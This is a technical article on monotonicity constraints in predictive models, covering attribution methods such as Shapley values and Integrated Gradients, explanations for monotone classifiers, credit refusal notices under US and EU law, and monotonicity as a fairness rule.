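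An example with invented numbers shows why a constraint is a poor remedy. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and 90% of the patients with asthma go to intensive care, chosen without regard to how ill they are. Everyone else gets ordinary care.

| Risk of death | No asthma | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary care | 10% | 16% |
| With intensive care | Not observed | 6% |
| In the hospital's records | 10% | 7% |
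| Predicted by a constrained model | 9.7% | 9.7% |

An unconstrained model learns the third row. If the modeller requires that asthma never lower the risk, the best the model can do is ignore asthma and predict the overall average of 9.7% for everyone. This removes the reversal, but the model still underestimates the 16% risk that an asthma patient would face with ordinary care. If the records also list inhaler prescriptions, the model could relearn the reversal through that column.

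The hospital needs to know how likely a patient is to die without intensive care. In this example, adding treatment as an input would let the model estimate that, because the first row puts the two groups in the right order. In practice, doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so asthma patients who received ordinary care are probably milder cases. The model would also need measures of severity on arrival, or evidence from a setting where treatment did not depend on asthma. Lenders have the same problem with credit limits and with loans they granted only to people they trusted.

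The third cause is that the expected direction is wrong. The risk of death can fall and then rise as the dose of a drug grows, because too small a dose leaves the illness untreated and too large a dose is toxic. Koklev notes that the effect of age on default is often U-shaped too, and advises leaving age unconstrained unless there is good evidence for one direction.

Forcing a single direction on a U-shaped relationship causes errors that more data cannot fix. Suppose the true risk of default is 12% for young borrowers, 6% for middle-aged ones and 10% for older ones, with equal numbers in each group. A model whose predictions cannot rise with age would predict 12%, 8% and 8%, overestimating the risk of middle-aged borrowers and underestimating that of older ones.

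Sometimes a modeller can avoid this by splitting the input. An age of 30 could become "15 years below 45" and an age of 60 "15 years above 45", with predicted risk increasing in both. This works only if the turning point is roughly the same for everyone. Buckmann and Potjagailo give an example from an OECD model of economic downturns, where house prices have no single direction but two measures of them do. Strong growth over five years can warn of a downturn, and so can a sharp fall over the latest quarter.

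More data helps distinguish noise from the other two causes, because noise fades as the sample grows. But a treatment effect and a true reversal both persist in any amount of data collected the same way, so telling them apart takes someone who knows how the hospital treats its patients or how the bank sets its limits.

### Whether constraints hide problems

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in a model that showed each input's effect as a readable curve. The same model contained similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which probably arose in the same way. If they had constrained asthma before training, its curve would have looked harmless, and they might never have looked for the other two. Critics of constraints can fairly object that an unconstrained, readable model is better at revealing faults in the data.

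Measuring how much the constraint worsens predictions would not have revealed the problem either. In the invented hospital, predicting 9.7% for everyone increases the Brier score by less than 0.1%, because few patients have asthma. Kriuk found the same mismatch on a larger scale. The unconstrained fire model that included location as an input moved against the textbook direction in about 48% of the weather effects tested, close to the 50% expected by chance, yet enforcing the textbook directions worsened performance by only 0.050.

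The objection is strong when a modeller constrains a model without first looking at the unconstrained one, but modellers can look first. Koklev recommends plotting the unconstrained model's curves before choosing constraints and comparing them with the constrained curves afterwards. Training a second model on tabular data takes little compute. Writing down the expected directions beforehand also helps, because someone who has recorded that asthma should raise the risk is more likely to notice a curve that falls.

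Constraints can also bring out a pattern that an unconstrained model misses. In the British inflation model, unemployment appears in two groups of inputs, one for demand and one for supply. Higher unemployment must lower predicted inflation in the demand group, because people spend less, and raise it in the supply group. The model showed rises and falls in demand that were largely missing from a version without these constraints. But the economists assumed the directions that separate demand from supply, which weakens this result as evidence. Since both versions make predictions from the same indicators, a good forecast can't show that the split is correct.

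For the asthma patients, the unconstrained curve was a useful warning, and a constraint makes sense only after the hospital has dealt with the cause of the reversal. If the corrected model still shows a small reversal in a group with few patients, it is most likely noise, and the constraint can remove it.

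## Whether explanations keep the direction of the model

A lender with a monotone model may still have to explain individual predictions, and the constraint on the model does not apply to the shares that an attribution method assigns to each input. With some methods, another late payment can raise a borrower's predicted risk while lowering the share assigned to late payments.

### Two ways to divide a prediction

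The lattice model described earlier predicts a risk of 0.1 for a borrower with the fewest late payments and the lowest debt. It predicts 0.4 if only late payments are raised to their maximum, 0.3 if only debt is, and 0.8 if both are. With the first borrower as the baseline, explaining the 0.8 prediction means dividing the difference of 0.7 between late payments and debt.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could change. Late payments add 0.3 if they change first and 0.5 if they change after debt, because the risk then goes from 0.3 to 0.8. Their share is the average, 0.4. Debt adds 0.2 if it changes first and 0.4 if it changes second, so its share is 0.3, and the two shares sum to 0.7.

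With n inputs, let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the borrower's values and all the others have their baseline values. The share of input i is

sᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly those inputs come before i in a random order. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version baseline Shapley to distinguish it from versions that define v(S) differently.

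Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs at once, along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the borrower's values x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

An input's share is the distance it moves multiplied by the average slope in that input along the line. In the lattice, the slope in late payments rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5, so the share for late payments is again 0.4.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients always agree on models that add up separate smooth curves and simple products of inputs, such as a single lattice without calibrators. The methods can disagree when the inputs interact in other ways, for example when the model takes the larger of two inputs or multiplies one by the square of another. Integrated Gradients also needs a slope,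 so it doesn't work for tree-based models.

### Demand monotonicity

The requirement that an input's share should not fall when the input rises comes from economics. In 1999 Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin compared ways of sharing a joint cost, such as the cost of a water system that serves several towns. Under demand monotonicity, a town cannot lower its bill by asking for more water while the other towns' demands stay the same.

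Sundararajan and Najmi apply the same rule to models, with the inputs as the towns and the prediction as the cost. If the model is increasing in an input, raising that input while holding the other inputs and the baseline fixed must never lower its share.

Baseline Shapley always passes. The share of input i is a weighted average of terms of the form

f(xᵢ, r) − f(x′ᵢ, r)

where r is some mixture of the borrower's values and the baseline values for the other inputs. Raising xᵢ changes only the first part of each term, and that part cannot fall because the model is increasing in the input. The weights are positive and stay the same, so the average cannot fall either.

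This proof needs the model to be increasing at every mixture r, including impossible ones, such as a record with more accounts ever 90 days late than ever 60 days late. If a lender has certified its model only for plausible records, the certificate doesn't guarantee demand monotonicity.

### When one input reveals another

SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, defines v(S) differently, as the average prediction over cases that match the borrower on the inputs in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that shares calculated this way can move in the wrong direction.

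Their example is the model f = 100x + y, with three equally likely cases in the data: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose f is a number of risk points, x = 1 marks a past bankruptcy and y = 1 marks a recent late payment. Both borrowers below have been bankrupt.

| What is known about the borrower | Average prediction, no late payment | Average prediction, late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 67.3 |
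| Bankruptcy only | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| Late-payment record only | 100 | 51 |
| Both | 100 | 101 |

For the borrower without a late payment, the late-payment record receives

[(100 − 67.3) + (100 − 100.5)] / 2 = 16.1

and for the borrower with one it receives

[(51 − 67.3) + (101 − 100.5)] / 2 = −7.9

The late payment raises the prediction from 100 to 101 but lowers the late-payment record's share by 24. In these data, everyone without a late payment has been bankrupt, so a clean payment record implies a bankruptcy. Conditional shares measure how much learning a value changes the expected prediction, and 16.1 is correct by that measure. But a borrower seeing both explanations would conclude that paying late lowers the risk score. Baseline Shapley, with both inputs zero in the baseline, gives the late-payment record 0 without a late payment and 1 with one.

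For the same reason, the conditional method can give shares to inputs that the model ignores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that some researchers want this, because it can expose an input that stands in for another, as a postcode may stand in for race. But this is a poor property in an explanation of how the model uses its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave shares to the other seven.

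That experiment showed no significant failures of demand monotonicity. But it used only one small dataset and two simple models, so it gives little evidence of how common such failures are in credit data, where many inputs are closely related.

This failure cannot occur when the inputs are statistically independent. The conditional shares then equal the average of baseline Shapley shares over baselines drawn from the data, and because none of those shares falls when the input rises, their average cannot fall either. Much of the software avoids the failure by assuming independence. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP is meant to estimate conditional shares but treats the inputs as independent when it calculates them. TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, has one variant that uses conditional averages and another that does not. A lender that reports "SHAP values" therefore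 needs to know which calculation its software performs.

Treating inputs as independent has a drawback too, because the method then evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial records that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, because it restricts only the direction of each effect, not its size.

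### When the path changes

Integrated Gradients can fail even when it uses a fixed baseline. Chen demonstrates this with an example from Friedman and Moulin:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

The output is zero at the baseline (0, 0) and increasing in both inputs. The table keeps x₂ at 1 and raises x₁.

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Share of x₁, Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
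| Share of x₂, Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Share of x₁, baseline Shapley | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Share of x₂, baseline Shapley | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The slope in x₁ is x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)². It depends only on the ratio of the two inputs, so it is constant along any straight line from (0, 0). On the line to (1, 1), the slope is 1/4 and x₁ increases by 1, so the share of x₁ is 0.25. On the line to (3, 1), x₁ increases by 3 but the slope is only 1/16, so its share is 3/16, or 0.1875. The share falls because raising x₁ moves the whole path into a region where the slope in x₁ is smaller. At x₁ = 99, the output is 0.99 and the share of x₁ is below 0.01.

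Chen argues that demand monotonicity is sometimes too strict, but his example doesn't show this. He uses a model that levels off, f = min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), and suggests that shares of 0.2 and 0.1 are right at (1, 1), while equal shares of 0.15 would be reasonable at (2, 2). He suggests that demand monotonicity forbids this change, but the property only covers changes in a single input, and here both inputs rise.

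The function x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂) supports his view better. At (3, 1), raising x₁ increases the output very little because the low value of x₂ limits it. Someone who wants to know which input limits the result might prefer shares of 0.19 for x₁ and 0.56 for x₂ to an equal split, but those shares would mislead someone comparing explanations before and after a change.

For that comparison, Chen proposes using the borrower's earlier record as the baseline. If only x₁ has changed since then, from 1 to 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire increase of 0.25 to x₁. This avoids the problem by explaining a change over time instead of a level of risk.

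No method can avoid the conflict altogether. Sundararajan and Najmi, building on Friedman and Moulin, prove that baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies demand monotonicity and the following conditions, apart from some technical ones:

- Linearity: the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each.
- Dummy: an input that the model ignores gets nothing.
- Affine scale invariance: changing an input's units or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves its share the same.
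- Symmetry: two inputs that the model treats identically get equal shares if their values and baselines are equal.

The theorem implicitly assumes that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. It would be false without this assumption, because doubled baseline Shapley shares would also satisfy all the listed conditions.

If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients is the only method left. Proportionality requires each input's share to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the total of its inputs. Suppose a model returns the cube of the total number of late payments on two accounts, and a borrower has five on one and one on the other. Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46.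 Since the methods differ, no method can satisfy both properties along with the rest of the list.

Demand monotonicity seems the more useful of the two for a monotone credit model, because borrowers are more likely to notice a share that moved the wrong way than two shares that are slightly out of proportion.

### Serious and milder late payments

Chen proves that if a model has strong pairwise monotonicity, Integrated Gradients gives the more serious of two inputs at least as large a share per unit of change from the baseline as the milder one. The model's slope in the more serious input is at least as steep at every point, so its average slope along the line from the baseline to the case being explained is too. Baseline Shapley can give the milder input the larger share per unit.

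In Chen's example, the model is f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ can stand for serious late payments and x₂ for milder ones. The borrower has four serious late payments and one milder late payment, and the baseline is zero. The last column below, computed from f, shows how much the output would fall if the borrower had one fewer late payment of that kind.

| | Baseline Shapley, per payment | Integrated Gradients, per payment | Fall in output with one fewer |
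|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payments | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Milder late payment | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. In half of the orders that baseline Shapley averages over, the milder payment comes first and is credited with the steepest part of the rise. The four serious payments always change together, so the credit for their combined effect is divided by four. A borrower could conclude that the milder payment did nearly twice as much damage as each serious one.

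Integrated Gradients ranks the two kinds correctly, but a borrower who used either method's shares to predict the effect of removing one late payment would greatly overestimate the improvement. Both methods divide up the whole difference in the model's output between a clean record and the borrower's, and the first late payments change that output most.

Chen also applied both methods to an unconstrained neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. When he added one payment 30–59 days late to a borrower's record, the predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, which violates monotonicity. The baseline Shapley share for such payments still rose, because it averages over many mixtures of the borrower's record and the baseline, and in most of them an extra late payment presumably raised the risk. The Integrated Gradients share fell, but it can also fall for a monotone model, so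 a reviewer could not have determined from either result whether the model was monotone.

Some results do prove a violation, because the theorems also work in reverse.

| Result | What it proves about the model |
|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley share falls when the input rises | Not increasing in that input |
| Baseline Shapley share rises when the input rises | Nothing |
| Integrated Gradients share falls when the input rises | Nothing |
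| Integrated Gradients share is negative for an input above its baseline | Not increasing in that input |
| Integrated Gradients gives the more serious input less per unit | No strong pairwise monotonicity |
| Baseline Shapley gives the more serious input less per unit | Nothing |

Integrated Gradients gave each payment 90 or more days late a smaller share than each payment 60–89 days late, which proves that Chen's network also lacked strong pairwise monotonicity. Chen then trained a model with that property built in. Baseline Shapley still put the payments in the wrong order for a borrower with two payments 90 or more days late and one 60–89 days late, so this error came from the explanation.

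### Adding up related inputs

Lenders may want to report one share for all late payments together instead of one for each kind. Adding the individual shares seems the obvious way to get it, but the total can fall when the borrower's record gets worse. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, show this with a model in which two inputs describe late payments and a third, such as an outside credit score, lowers the risk:

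f = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The baseline is zero, and the borrower's inputs change from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2).

| Baseline Shapley share | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| x₂ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both kinds of late payment | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| x₃ | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The share of x₁ rises, as demand monotonicity requires. But x₁ alone is now high enough to offset the good credit score and produce a high risk, so the share of x₂ drops by more than the share of x₁ rises. With Integrated Gradients, the total for late payments falls from 2.00 to 1.50.

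Chen and colleagues recommend treating the related inputs as a single input when calculating Shapley values. The group's values then all change from baseline to actual together. The proof for baseline Shapley still applies, because raising any member of the group can only raise the first part of each term. In the example, the group's share stays at about 1.00.

They found the same problem in a model trained on credit data. A borrower had two payments 90 or more days late, two 60–89 days late and five 30–59 days late. When one of the five moved into the 60–89 day band, the summed share for late payments decreased with both ordinary methods, but not with the Owen value, which calculates the group's share first and then divides it among the members.

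The result depends on which inputs are grouped together. Chen and colleagues advise grouping inputs that describe the same characteristic. Late payments and income should be in separate groups, since there is no reason to expect their combined share to follow either one.

### Two other properties with similar names

Demand monotonicity compares two cases under one model, while strong monotonicity, which the economist Peyton Young introduced in 1985, compares two models on one case. In Sundararajan and Najmi's version, if one increasing model is at least as steep in an input as another at every point, that input's share must be at least as large under the first model.

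A method can satisfy demand monotonicity but violate strong monotonicity. Suppose x takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often and is independent of the other input. One model adds √x to its output and another adds x, which is steeper throughout. When x = 2, averaging over baselines gives x a share of √2 − (1 + √2 + √3)/3, or about 0.03, in the flatter model. In the steeper model its share is exactly 0, because 2 is the average of 1, 2 and 3. Demand monotonicity holds here, but strong monotonicity fails because x gets a smaller share in the steeper model. With a single baseline of x = 1, the shares are 0.41 in the flatter model and 1 in the steeper one, which is the order strong monotonicity requires.

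The SHAP paper calls this property consistency and argues that it makes the symmetry condition unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with a rule that always changes the inputs in the same order. The rule satisfies consistency but not symmetry, because for a product of three inputs it attributes the whole output to the last one changed.

Some software also calculates a monotonicity score to test whether an explanation ranks the inputs correctly. The version in IBM's AI Explainability 360 starts from a baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, from least to most important according to the explanation. The explanation passes if no switch lowers the probability of the predicted class.

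This score is useless for many monotone models. If a model's predicted risk rises with every input and the borrower is above the baseline on all of them, the risk never falls at any step, whatever the order. Random shares would therefore pass if the predicted class were "default", and even perfect shares would usually fail if it were "repayment".

### Explanations that monotonicity makes easy

Another kind of explanation lists inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. The list is minimal if removing any input would break this guarantee.

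For an arbitrary model, checking that fixing some inputs guarantees the decision can mean trying every combination of the remaining inputs. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a monotone model it is enough to try two combinations, one with all the remaining inputs at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. If both give the same decision, every other combination does too, because its output lies between those two.

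They illustrate the method with a model that grades students from marks out of 10:

score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project)

A score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5. The method lets one mark at a time take any value, and sets it back to the student's actual mark if the grade could change.

| Mark freed | Grade at lowest values | Grade at highest values | Decision |
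|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Keep in the explanation |
| Exam | E | A | Keep in the explanation |
| Homework | A | A | Leave out |
| Project, with homework still free | A | A | Leave out |

The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A. The method runs the model twice per input, for eight runs here, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. It needs no access to the model's internals.

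These explanations also keep the direction of the model. If three late payments are enough for a refusal whatever the other inputs are, four are enough too. However, the list of inputs may no longer be minimal, because a worse value on one input can make another unnecessary.

The method assumes the model is monotone in every input. If a lender's model also uses the purpose of the loan, the lender could keep that input fixed throughout. The guarantee would still hold, but the list might include the purpose unnecessarily.

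A decision can also have several minimal explanations, and the order in which the method frees the inputs determines which one it finds. Listing them all is much harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a monotone model with N inputs has more than about N/2 of them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their tests, a logic solver still found all the explanations for every case. Running the models took almost all the time. With the corrected predictions of Sivaraman and colleagues, where each prediction needs its own search, a case took 106 seconds on average.

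They compared the method with Anchor, which looks for similar rules by sampling.

| | Bankruptcy risk (39 cases) | Diabetes (69 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Model runs, monotone method | 24 | 16 |
| Anchor rules with exceptions | 64.1% | 18.8% |

The last row is somewhat harsh on Anchor because a single exception anywhere in the input space counts against it, while Anchor is designed to find rules that hold with high probability. But an applicant who is told that two facts settled a decision would probably not expect exceptions.

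*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) overstates the role of monotonicity by calling it the most important assumption that makes logic-based explanations computable. Marques-Silva and colleagues cite methods for linear models and naive Bayes classifiers that are fast without relying on monotonicity.

A list of sufficient inputs does not show how much each one matters. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) want to combine the two approaches by basing Shapley values on sufficient explanations. One of their examples against ordinary SHAP scores is a small model with two yes-or-no inputs, where fixing one input settles the prediction. That input gets a score of 0 and the other gets 0.25. The decisive input raises the output by 1.5 for one value of the other input and lowers it by 0.5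 for the other value, and these contributions cancel out in the Shapley average. With a monotone model and a single baseline, an input's contributions all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel.

Shapley values can be hard to calculate even when the model is monotone. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of weighted voting, where a motion passes if the votes in favour carry enough weight. This model is monotone, since another vote in favour can never defeat a motion. Calculating each voter's exact Shapley value is still #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Faster methods exist when the weights are small whole numbers, but in general software has to estimate the shares by sampling. Sampling error can then reverse a small difference between two borrowers' shares, even under a method that satisfies demand monotonicity exactly.

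## Credit decisions: reasons for refusal, advice and fairness

When an American lender refuses someone credit, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they have the right to ask for them. Applicants naturally read these reasons as advice on what to change before they apply again. That advice is reliable only if the lender's model responds to changes in the direction people expect.

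### From the score to the notice

Suppose a lender awards points for four facts about each applicant, adds them up and refuses anyone who scores below 240. One applicant has a single credit card, with a limit of 4,000 and a balance of 3,000.

| | Applicant's record | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | 75% | 45 | 75 | 65 |
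| Late payments in the past two years | 1 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Average age of accounts | 4 years | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 30,000 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | | 190 | 245 | 255 |

The lender refuses the application and has to choose which reasons to give, which lenders call reason codes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires the lender to give them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it.

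Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the cut-off. Card use then comes first, at 30 points below the average, followed by late payments at 20 points below. The lender may instead use the average for all applicants, which puts late payments first. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

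For a model that only adds up points, these shortfalls are baseline Shapley shares, averaged over the comparison group, with the sign reversed. More complicated models need an attribution method, and the choice of method can change the reasons given for refusal.

The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. It also doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant in the example might therefore see only "share of card limit used" and have to guess whether to raise or lower it, though nearly everyone would guess that using less of the limit is better.

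### What the applicant does next

Whether that guess is right depends on how the lender awards points for card use. The unconstrained model below has a dip in the middle, perhaps because of noise in the training data. The monotone model removes the dip by giving the two bands involved the same number of points. The other three factors work the same way in both models.

| Share of card limit used | Points, unconstrained model | Points, monotone model |
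|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 10–29% | 70 | 70 |
| 30–59% | 35 | 40 |
| 60–89% | 45 | 40 |
| 90% or more | 20 | 20 |

The next table gives the applicant's total score after various attempts to act on the notice.

| Action | Share of limit used | Score, unconstrained model | Score, monotone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 190 | 185 |
| Pay off 1,000 | 50% | 180 | 185 |
| Pay off 2,000 | 25% | 215 | 215 |
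| Pay off 2,700 | 7.5% | 235 | 235 |
| Open a second card with a limit of 2,000 and owe the same total | 50% | 165 | 170 |

Under the unconstrained model, an applicant who pays off 1,000 loses 10 points. The stated reason was still true, because people just above the cut-off earn 30 more points for card use on average. But that difference doesn't mean that every step towards their card use raises the score.

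Under the monotone model, no repayment lowers the score, but paying off 1,000 doesn't raise it, and paying off 2,700 still leaves the applicant five points short. The score would then rise by 20 points to 255 once the late payment is more than two years old, but that could take almost two years.

The second card causes a problem because it changes another input too. It lowers the share of the limit used from 75% to 50%, as the notice seemed to recommend, but it also halves the average age of the accounts, which cuts the points for that factor from 35 to 20. The applicant ends up with 170 points instead of 185, even though the model has not violated any constraint.

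A lender could give better advice by running the model on the changes an applicant is considering. Monotonicity makes this easier. If the best possible value of one factor still leads to a refusal, no improvement in that factor alone is enough. If it leads to an approval, the lender can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. For card use in whole percentages, that takes about seven runs of the model instead of up to 101. An applicant who does better than the threshold will also be approved, provided the other inputs, the model and the cut-off stay the same.

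### What the law requires

American law requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, but it does not require the reasons to make sense as advice. Under the rule's text, quoted in *reg b adverse action* on a website for bankers, lenders may not tell applicants merely that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a main one. This applies even if the applicant cannot see how the factor relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. A lender with a non-monotone model can therefore comply fully and still mislead applicants about how to improve their chances.

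The CFPB stated in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms still had to meet the notice requirements, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew this circular and a later one about the use of sample forms, and it lists both in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still meet the notice requirements, because the regulation and its commentary remain in force and make no exception for complex models.

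Regulation B's rule on age is the closest it comes to requiring monotonicity. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a scoring system may use age only if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. If it gives points by age group, older applicants must therefore get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. This applies even if the risk of default is U-shaped in age, so that the oldest applicants are riskier than the middle-aged. The rule does not require monotonicity, because the points may rise and fall freely among applicants under 62.

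European law comes closer to requiring useful advice. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2025 case involving the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving people a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the model is not monotone, a company could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a larger debt would have led to approval.

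The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention when a lender assesses someone automatically. That right includes a clear explanation of the assessment. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

None of these American or European rules requires a credit model to be monotone. The expectation that it should be comes from industry practice and, according to the industry, from supervisors.

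### Palatability

FICO calls this expectation palatability. *Trusted AI*, a two-part article by FICO on its own methods, uses the term to mean reasonable and acceptable behaviour, which banks often have to demonstrate to a regulator. FICO admits that the concept is fuzzy. The company first checks what its model has learned for bias, then whether the score responds reasonably when the inputs change. Because FICO sells credit scores and the technology behind them, the article is good evidence of its own practice but weak evidence of what regulators demand.

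Traditional scorecards, like the one in the example, make this check easy because anyone can read the points for each factor. To make neural networks easier to check, FICO limits each hidden unit to one or two inputs. The modeller then labels each input +1, −1 or 0, and training assigns labels to the hidden units. According to FICO, a connection between units with the same label must have a positive weight, and a connection between units with opposite labels must have a negative weight.

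In FICO's example, the ratio of payments to balance feeds a hidden unit with a weight of −2.2, and that unit feeds the score with a weight of −1.7. A higher ratio lowers the unit's value, which raises the score. The design therefore allows negative weights, as long as their signs cancel along every path from a constrained input. FICO updates the hidden units' labels after each training step so that the network does not learn relationships that break the constraint.

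### Violations in readable models

Models that are easy to read can still give unreasonable results. Chen and Ye tested neural additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a reviewer can plot everything the model does. The models violated monotonicity and pairwise monotonicity on data from three fields.

| Data | Expected behaviour | Unconstrained additive model |
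|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | A payment 60–89 days late counts at least as much as one 30–59 days late | Beyond the first late payment, the milder kind counted for more |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | More felonies never lower the predicted risk | One felony added 0.41, but three added only 0.37 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | A felony counts at least as much as a misdemeanour | One of each added 0.65, far more than three felonies |
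| Heart failure (299 patients) | High blood pressure and diabetes are harmful, and worse than smoking | Both appeared to help survival, and smoking was worse than either |

A model that constrained each input and required weak pairwise monotonicity still ranked some criminal records in the wrong order. On COMPAS, two felonies added 0.37 to the predicted risk, while one felony and one misdemeanour added 0.50. Chen and Ye obtained the right order only with a third model, which handled the related inputs together and required strong pairwise monotonicity. It gave 0.54 for the two felonies and 0.53 for the mixed record.

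The third model also removed the incentive to pay late that appeared in the weaker credit model. For the same applicant, leaving the 30–59 day debt unpaid for another month now raises the risk value slightly, from 3.1 to 3.2. More data might never have corrected the fault because, as Chen and Ye point out, borrowers who learned of the reversal would avoid the penalised combination of late payments, and that combination would disappear from later data.

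The constraints barely reduced accuracy. AUC rose slightly on all three datasets compared with the unconstrained additive model, and only the classification error on COMPAS got worse, from 34.1% to 34.3%. But the model became harder to read. For up to two late payments of each kind, three separate curves have nine values to inspect in total, while the combined table has 27. Chen and Ye enforced the constraints by penalizing violations at a grid of points during training, so they have no proof that the model obeys them everywhere.

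### Monotonicity as a rule of fairness

Wang and Gupta argue that a model should never penalise people for having more of a quality that ought to count in their favour. They present this as a rule about how to treat each person, whatever the average outcome for any group. They trained a neural network on the records of 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their university grades and admission test scores. Given two students with a test score of 15, it rated the one with a grade average of 2.7 above the one with 3.5. If a law school used these predictions to award scholarships, the student with the better grades would have a legitimate complaint, however accurate the model was overall.

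Noise in the data could explain this reversal, but Wang and Gupta point out that accurate data could also produce one. For example, a large university might give every student a 2.7. If its students usually pass the bar exam, a 2.7 would predict success better than some higher grades. A modeller who uses monotonicity only to improve predictions should then drop the constraint or add the university as an input. Someone who uses it as a rule of fairness would keep it, because students should not be penalised for earning better grades. The two justifications usually support the same constraint, so a lender may not notice which one it relies on until they conflict.

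Monotonicity does little to prevent bias between groups. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 100 points, adds 2 for each month of on-time rent on record and approves anyone with at least 120. Paying rent on time never lowers a score. Two groups of tenants have all paid on time for 24 months, but landlords reported these payments for 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. Tenants with reported payments score 148 and the others score 100, so the lender approves 80% of the first group and 30% of the second.

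The weakness in this example also occurs in practice. FICO says that its Score 10T includes rental data, but that consumers benefit only if someone reports their payments to the credit bureaus. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

Wang and Gupta prove a limit on such gaps, but it is loose enough to allow the whole gap in the example. Suppose a model never favours a person in the first group over a person in the second who matches them on every other input. The first group's approval rate can then be at most C times the second's. C is found by dividing the proportion of the first group with each combination of other inputs by the proportion of the second group with the same combination, and taking the largest result. In the example, C is 0.8/0.3,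 or about 2.67. Any model that ignores group membership already meets the condition of not favouring the first group, so requiring the score to rise with rent payments adds no protection.

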